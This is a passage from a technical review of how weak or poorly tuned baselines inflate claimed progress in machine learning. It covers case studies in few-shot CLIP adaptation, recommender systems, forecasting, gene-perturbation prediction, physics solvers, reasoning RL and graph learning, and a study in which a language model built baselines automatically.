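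Retraining CLIP without the test classes is impractical, so they tried to remove the knowledge from the finished model, a process called unlearning. For each weight θᵢ, they calculated the average squared gradient of the error on the dataset to forget, Fᵢ, and on other datasets to retain, Rᵢ. A large value means that the weight matters for that data. If Fᵢ exceeds αRᵢ, the method shrinks the weight:

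θᵢ ← θᵢ × min(λRᵢ/Fᵢ, 1),

where α controls how many weights change and λ how strongly. They did this separately for seven datasets, including cars, dogs, birds and flowers. Zero-shot accuracy on the forgotten dataset fell to almost nothing, while accuracy on five other datasets fell by less than three points on average.

Thirteen adaptation methods then lost about 55 points on average. CoOp fell from 71.4% to 15.3%, and LoRA from 74.9% to 19.2%. Some rankings also changed. Kravets and colleagues also tested their own method, SEPRES, which combines an existing prompt-tuning method with a learned correction to each class's text vector. It fell only from 75.4% to 56.4%.

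To check the unlearning, they trained small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet. Some were trained without the dogs, birds or vehicles, while another was trained on everything and then unlearned one of these groups. Most methods scored about the same in both cases, but no method other than SEPRES averaged more than 14% on any group. Because nearly all the scores were so low, their similarity is weak evidence that unlearning classes is equivalent to never training on them.

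The SEPRES results suggest that unlearning a class differs from never having seen it. On birds, SEPRES scored 34.7% after unlearning but only 17.5% when the model had never seen birds, and it also scored higher after unlearning on dogs and vehicles. Unlearning may have hidden some knowledge that SEPRES could recover from a few examples, in which case its large lead after unlearning would overstate how well it learns new classes. It was still the best method on classes the models had never seen, but by a much smaller margin.

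Unlearning could also cause the opposite error, making the test harder than learning a new class. A model that has never seen a bird species may still have good features for birds in general, whereas unlearning deliberately weakens the features most useful for the unlearned dataset. The comparison didn't include a plain linear classifier, which would have helped to show whether the image features survived, or full fine-tuning, which would have helped to show whether a few examples could restore them.

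Comparisons on the same model are still useful despite prior exposure. If full fine-tuning and MaPLe both start from CLIP, they have the same prior exposure, so a tie still means that the prompts are unnecessary for that score. But some methods may be better at using what CLIP has already learned and others at learning something new, so the ranking may not hold for classes that CLIP has never seen. Researchers could test this more directly with images of things that first appeared after the model was trained, such as newly released products.

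## Simple baselines in other fields and their automatic construction

As in few-shot learning, researchers who rechecked published results in recommender systems, forecasting, genetics, physics and language-model training often found that a simple method matched or beat the newer ones. The original comparisons shared several mistakes with early few-shot research. In 2026, Ellington and colleagues had a language model build baselines for 36 published scientific tasks. The baselines matched or beat the published deep-learning method on 12 of them.

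*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers about evaluation in machine learning. It lists few-shot classification as one of eight areas in which simple methods did about as well as newer ones, or better. In information retrieval, for example, a non-neural method from 2004 outperformed every neural method developed up to 2019. The review collected papers that study evaluation problems, so it shows how many fields have these problems but not what share of results they affect.

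### Recommender systems

A recommender system ranks items, such as films, by how likely a user is to want them. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed deep-learning recommenders. They could reproduce only seven with the original code and data. They then ran simple methods under the same test conditions.

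The simplest baseline recommends the most popular items to everyone. Another recommends items similar to those the user already likes, and measures the similarity of items i and j by

sᵢⱼ = rᵢ·rⱼ / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖ + h),

where rᵢ lists all users' responses to item i, and h lowers the similarity of items that have few responses. Other baselines compare users instead of items, or follow random walks between users and the items they chose. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 settings of each tunable baseline on each dataset. For the neural methods, they used the settings that the original papers reported as best.

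Six of the seven neural methods often did worse than a simple one. The table gives results for two of the six, CMN and NeuMF. Each score is the percentage of tests in which the top five recommendations included the item the user had chosen.

| Neural method and dataset | Most popular items | Best neighbour or random-walk method | Neural method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN on CiteULike | 18.0 | 82.3 | 80.7 |
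| CMN on Epinions | 54.3 | 38.2 | 42.0 |
| NeuMF on Pinterest | 16.6 | 71.1 | 70.2 |
| NeuMF on MovieLens | 30.4 | 49.2 | 54.9 |

On Epinions, CMN beat all the personalised baselines but lost by 12 points to simply recommending the most popular items, a baseline that the original CMN paper had not tested. NeuMF clearly won on MovieLens until Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues added SLIM, a linear model from 2011, which scored 55.9%. The small gaps on CiteULike and Pinterest are weaker evidence, because the table shows whichever of four baselines had the best test score.

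One method, SpectralCF, had beaten every baseline by a wide margin on the data split published with it. Item popularity in that test set was very different from what a random split would produce. On new random splits, SpectralCF did no better than recommending the most popular items. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues asked the SpectralCF team about the split but received no explanation.

The seventh method, Mult-VAE, scored 10% to 20% higher than the simplest baselines. It also found more relevant items than SLIM on a dataset of Netflix ratings, but the two tied on the ranking measure both had been tuned for. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger study, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

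The main mistake here is poor tuning of the baseline, which also made SimpleShot's unscaled features look weak. The NeuMF paper, for example, varied only the number of neighbours in its item-similarity baseline.

### Time-series forecasting

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested five Transformers on long forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, road traffic and exchange rates. Earlier papers had compared these Transformers, which predict all the future steps at once, with baselines that predict one step at a time and feed each prediction back in, so that errors accumulate. The Transformers' lead could therefore have come from predicting all the steps at once instead of from attention, the mechanism they use to relate the points of a series to one another.

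To separate the two, Zeng and colleagues built a baseline that also predicts all steps at once but has no attention:

x̂ = Wx.

Here x holds the last L values of a series, x̂ holds the next T values, and W is a T × L matrix of weights. A variant called NLinear subtracts the last observed value before applying the weights and adds it back afterwards. This helps when the level of the series drifts. NLinear had a lower squared error than FEDformer, the strongest Transformer, at all four forecast lengths on all nine datasets.

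The comparison was unequal in one respect, because the linear models received 336 past steps and the Transformers received 96. A separate experiment measured the errors of the plain linear model with 96 steps, which allows an equal comparison on two datasets.

| Dataset and steps ahead | NLinear, 336 past steps | Plain linear, 96 past steps | FEDformer, 96 past steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| exchange rates, 96 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 0.148 |
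| exchange rates, 336 | 0.331 | 0.301 | 0.460 |
| exchange rates, 720 | 1.033 | 0.763 | 1.195 |
| transformer temperature, 96 | 0.374 | 0.400 | 0.376 |
| transformer temperature, 336 | 0.429 | 0.479 | 0.459 |
| transformer temperature, 720 | 0.440 | 0.515 | 0.506 |

With equal inputs, the linear model still wins easily on exchange rates but loses narrowly on the second dataset, which records the temperature of electrical transformers. Zeng and colleagues defend the unequal inputs by arguing that each type of model got the length that suited it. When they lengthened the input, the linear models improved, while the Transformers stayed level or got worse. This defence is reasonable, since fair tuning need not produce identical settings. Zeng and colleagues also copied the scores of four of the five Transformers from an earlier paper, as Wang and colleagues had done for SimpleShot's rivals.

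Two further experiments support the view that attention contributed little on these datasets. Zeng and colleagues simplified one Transformer, Informer, in stages until only a linear layer remained, and its error on 96-step exchange-rate forecasts fell from 0.847 to 0.084. They also shuffled the input values. On exchange rates, this raised the linear model's average error by 27% but left FEDformer's unchanged, so FEDformer made almost no use of their order. But on temperature data, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73%.

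Zeng and colleagues limit their conclusion to the existing benchmarks and note that a one-layer linear model cannot easily handle abrupt changes. The result also applies only to the Transformers they tested, and a different design might make better use of a long input.

### Predicting the effects of changing genes

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a gene in a cell and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Several research groups trained large models on data from millions of cells, partly to predict such responses without an experiment. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five of these models and two other deep-learning methods.

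In the first test, each model had to predict the result of activating two genes together. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 100 single-gene experiments and 62 gene pairs, then tested them on 62 other pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. The main baseline adds the effects of the two genes:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀,

where y₀ is the activity (on a logarithmic scale) in untreated cells, and y_A and y_B are the activities after changing one gene. If a responding gene has an activity of 2.0 in untreated cells, 3.0 after activating A and 2.5 after activating B, the baseline predicts 3.5 for the pair. It never uses the data on pairs, yet every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error.

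Biologists are especially interested in pairs whose joint effect differs from this sum. By definition, the additive baseline cannot predict these interactions, but none of the deep-learning models found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

The second test used single genes that were absent from the training experiments. No deep-learning model consistently beat a linear model, or even the average response across the training experiments. Pre-training helped when the data were suitable. A linear model whose description of each gene came from similar experiments in another type of cell consistently beat all the other models.

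The earlier papers had included baselines, but some were easy to beat. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that GEARS, one of the tested methods, outperformed a no-change baseline, a model that spreads effects along a network of genes, and an older deep-learning method called CPA. But CPA was not designed for genes absent from training. The linear model in the paper on scGPT, another tested method, apparently predicted no change for any such gene. As with the weakest few-shot baselines, a poor implementation made simple methods in general look inadequate.

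Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers of the tested models to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA less accurate, so the published comparison uses the original version. Later studies mostly agree with the result. *Systema* (2025) finds that simple averages do about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also report a simple baseline that beats the best deep-learning methods.

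The strongest counterargument is that the result may depend on the choice of measure. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, reports that several newer benchmarks use measures on which the large models do better, and that "the jury is still out on this matter". It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

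### Solving equations in physics

Partial differential equations describe quantities that vary in space and time, such as the flow of air around a wing. Standard solvers approximate the solution on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to solve these equations faster.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) sets two rules for a fair test of speed. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds on a fine grid and one second on a coarse grid, and a neural network takes two seconds to reach the accuracy of the coarse grid. The network would look 50 times as fast as the solver on the fine grid, but at equal accuracy it is half as fast. The second rule is to use an efficient standard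 solver, since a poorly chosen one can be orders of magnitude slower.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers on equations related to fluids that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard solver. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. Of those 76, 60 broke at least one rule, two more may have, and 14 passed. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure, they usually gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. Papers that passed tended to claim smaller gains, such as solving one equation 4.1 times as fast, while some of the others claimed speed-ups of 10,000 times or more.

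McGreivy and Hakim also re-ran ten comparisons with a better solver. It was at least 100 times as fast as the original baseline in nine cases, and it beat the neural method in seven. They chose mostly highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. Only four of the 82 papers reported that machine learning was slower, which they take as a sign that many negative results go unpublished.

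Breaking the first rule is like comparing few-shot methods that use different backbones. In both cases, a difference in test conditions gets mistaken for an advantage of the new method.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's answers to mathematical problems. The model attempts many problems, and training makes rewarded kinds of answer more likely. In 2025, several papers reported gains from surprisingly little information, such as a single training example or random rewards.

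The natural baseline is the same model before this training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven of these papers in 2025 and found that most reported a much lower score for the starting model than its developers or standardised evaluations had. In several cases, the trained model scored below the starting model's correct score.

A language model's score can depend on the wording of the prompt, the randomness of its output, and the program that extracts the final answer. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems but scores only 45% because the program doesn't recognise correct answers in the wrong format. If training teaches the model the expected format and raises its score to 62%, only two of the 17 points gained come from solving more problems. Better prompts and settings could have recovered the other 15 without training.

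Few-shot researchers made a similar mistake with full fine-tuning of CLIP, which looked useless until Mrabah and colleagues corrected the step size. Reinforcement learning may still improve reasoning despite the criticism by Chandak and colleagues, because an understated baseline score leaves the size of the gain unknown. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later studied why experiments on these surprising claims disagree, and linked the disagreement to how well the starting model suits the task.

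### Why weak baselines persist

Researchers usually tune their own method more than the methods they compare it with, and this alone can create a lead. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each is normally distributed across settings with a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher tries 35 settings of one method and only one of the other, the best of the 35 will lead by about two points on average. The researcher may not notice the imbalance, because they do most of the tuning while developing the method.

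Later papers also reuse weak baselines. After NeuMF appeared, several papers treated it as a leading method and compared their own neural networks with it, although a tuned linear model was at least as good. Copying scores from earlier papers also keeps baselines weak, because the copied scores don't reflect better ways to train the method that researchers have found since.

Building a strong baseline can require knowledge that the researcher lacks. Choosing an efficient solver for a particular equation takes experience in numerical computing, which an expert in neural networks may not have. The original paper may also omit important details. Liao and colleagues describe an example from reinforcement learning, where PPO replaced an older method called TRPO. PPO came with several programming refinements that made more difference than the change of algorithm, since PPO without them did worse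 than TRPO with them.

A strong competitor makes a new method look less impressive. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues observe that a paper can often be published if its method beats existing ones on only one or two datasets and measures. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, point out that researchers typically choose the competitors, re-score them, and decide which benchmarks to report. All three choices give an author room to favour the new method, though each may be innocent. In three of the papers on equations, the abstract compared the new method with a weaker baseline than the one in the results or appendix.

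### A survey of graph learning

Graph learning applies machine learning to networks, such as molecules made of linked atoms or papers linked by citations. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% had at least one result that was significantly worse than one already published in another paper for the same method.

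That figure counts papers, so it can be high even if few results fall short. The collection has about 31 results per paper, so if only 3.5% of results fell short, scattered at random, about 67% of papers would contain at least one. The actual share of results that fall short varies by dataset and reaches 29.6% on the Actor dataset. Some shortfalls will be due to chance, because the survey compares each result with the best of many published values and does not correct for the number of comparisons. Others may come from differences in test conditions that the extraction failed to separate.

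Ritzert's measure of severity is more informative. It gives the share of a method's distance from the record that disappears when the best published value replaces the one in the paper:

|paper's value − best published value| / |paper's value − record|.

If a paper lists a baseline at 70%, another paper had obtained 76% with it, and the record is 80%, the shortfall is 6 points of the 10-point gap to the record, or 60%. This share was at least half in 38.5% of cases, so many of the shortfalls are large enough to change a reader's view of the baseline.

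The survey also checked a simple baseline that ignores the links and uses only each item's features. On Cornell, a small dataset, the best published version of this baseline beat every other kind of method in 57.3% of the papers that used it. This makes Cornell a poor test of whether a method uses links well, for the same reason that mini-ImageNet is a poor test of adaptation. In one comparison of benchmark use, 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers still included Cornell or similar old datasets.

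### Baselines built by a language model

Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply the baselines that researchers leave out. They chose 36 prediction tasks from papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. The tasks include predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein, how well a substance dissolves, and what type a nerve cell is.

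Each attempt went as follows.

1. The language model, Claude Opus 5, received the training data, the test inputs and a description of the task. It had no internet access and no pre-trained networks.
2. It wrote one program, which could run for up to 30 minutes on four processor cores without a graphics processor.
3. The program estimated its own accuracy on part of the training data and saved predictions for the test data.
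4. A separate system scored the predictions against the test answers, which the language model never received.

Ellington and colleagues made five independent attempts at each task. To compare tasks with different measures, they defined

simple baseline strength = (baseline − trivial) / (published − trivial),

where the three terms are the scores of the new baseline, a trivial predictor and the published deep-learning method. A strength of 0 means that the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and a strength of 1 means that it matches the published method.

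One task is to predict the force of a person's fingers from recordings of nerve signals in the muscles. The trivial predictor has an error of 5.59 and the published method an error of 1.95. A baseline with an error of 1.91 has a strength of

(1.91 − 5.59) / (1.95 − 5.59) = −3.68 / −3.64 ≈ 1.01,

which was the median result for this task. The formula works for errors as well as accuracies because the minus signs cancel.

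The strengths of each task's median attempt had a median of 95.5% and a mean of 85.7% across the 36 tasks. The mean is lower because six tasks scored below 50%. All six used raw sequences or molecular structures as inputs instead of tables of numbers. But the language model did well on several other tasks with the same kinds of input, so the type of input cannot fully explain the low scores.

Baselines with a strength of 95% can differ greatly in how close their errors are to the published method's. For the solubility of organic substances, the trivial predictor's error is 1.10 and the published method's is 0.95, so a baseline with a strength of 95% has an error less than 1% above the published one. For the energies of carbon chains, the two errors are 11.2 and 0.254, so a baseline with the same strength has an error of about 0.80, more than three times the published one. Researchers should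 therefore report the original scores alongside the strength.

Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no score, nearly all because of ordinary programming errors. Ellington and colleagues left these out of the medians. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median at 95.5%.

The baselines were not always simple. The instructions called for "a reasonable baseline model", and the limits on time and equipment were supposed to keep it simple. Among the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used boosted decision trees and 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. A small neural network can still be a useful baseline if it lacks the new component, but its score alone does not show that the component is absent.

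The language model could also read the published score in the task description for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. The score does not reveal the test answers, and an audit found no program in the main experiment that used it, but seeing the score may still have influenced how the model worked. The papers or datasets may also have been in the model's training data, which the audit could not detect.

In a separate experiment on nine tasks, Ellington and colleagues withheld the description and supplied only the data format and, in some conditions, text from the paper. Even with the full text, the median strength on the finger-force task fell from 1.01 to 0.15. The original description had asked for a separate model for each person and direction of movement, which the new version did not mention. Across the nine tasks, removing the paper's text lowered the median strength only from 0.88 to 0.82.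 With the abstract and a tenth of the training data, the median was 0.62.

More computing time may help too. On the same nine tasks, mean strength rose from 0.88 with one attempt to 0.96 with five hours of repeated improvement. The difference was not statistically significant, and the longer runs also had access to fuller task descriptions.

The 12 matches are good evidence that a simple method can often reach a published score, but they do not refute the 12 published results. Ellington and colleagues compared their baselines with published figures and did not re-run the deep-learning methods. For 13 tasks, they compared their result on one split of the data with a single published figure from a study that had used several splits. All the tasks came from papers with public data, so the results may not represent the wider literature.

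### Comparing remedies

Each of the main remedies catches a different kind of weak baseline.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| maintained leaderboard | a baseline score below one already published | a simple method that nobody has tried, or scores from incompatible tests |
| automatic baseline | a simple method missing from the paper | a strong baseline that the language model fails to build |
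| reporting rules | unequal tuning, accuracy or information | violations that reviewers have no time or code to check |

Leaderboards may help keep baseline scores up to date. Ritzert found fewer outdated baseline scores on the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a manually maintained leaderboard. The leaderboard may not be the cause, because rates were also lower on a fairly recent benchmark, which suggests that a dataset's age matters. A leaderboard could also encourage researchers to copy scores, so it is best used to check their own runs. If a researcher's run of a baseline scores well below the leaderboard, the researcher should find out why before using that result.

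Automatic baselines could help reviewers most, since they rarely have time to build their own. Submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026. The results by Ellington and colleagues suggest that a strong automatic baseline is a good reason to ask the authors for a better comparison. A weak one is little evidence for the new method, because the language model may have missed an instruction or made a programming error. The test covered only supervised prediction, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for reinforcement learning or text generation.

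Reporting rules can address problems that a score does not reveal, as the fairness checklist given earlier does for few-shot learning and the two rules of McGreivy and Hakim do for equation solvers. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that authors often share the code for their method but not for tuning, data preparation or baselines, so a useful rule would require them to share all of this code. Rules take authors some effort to follow, and they achieve little unless journals and conferences enforce them. McGreivy and Hakim therefore call for changes to both researchers' habits and the incentives that reward positive results.

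A published critique can also supply the missing baseline. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* (2025) introduces a deep-learning method and compares it with the linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, among other methods. They had defined the model exactly and published their code, so later researchers could use it without designing a strong baseline themselves.
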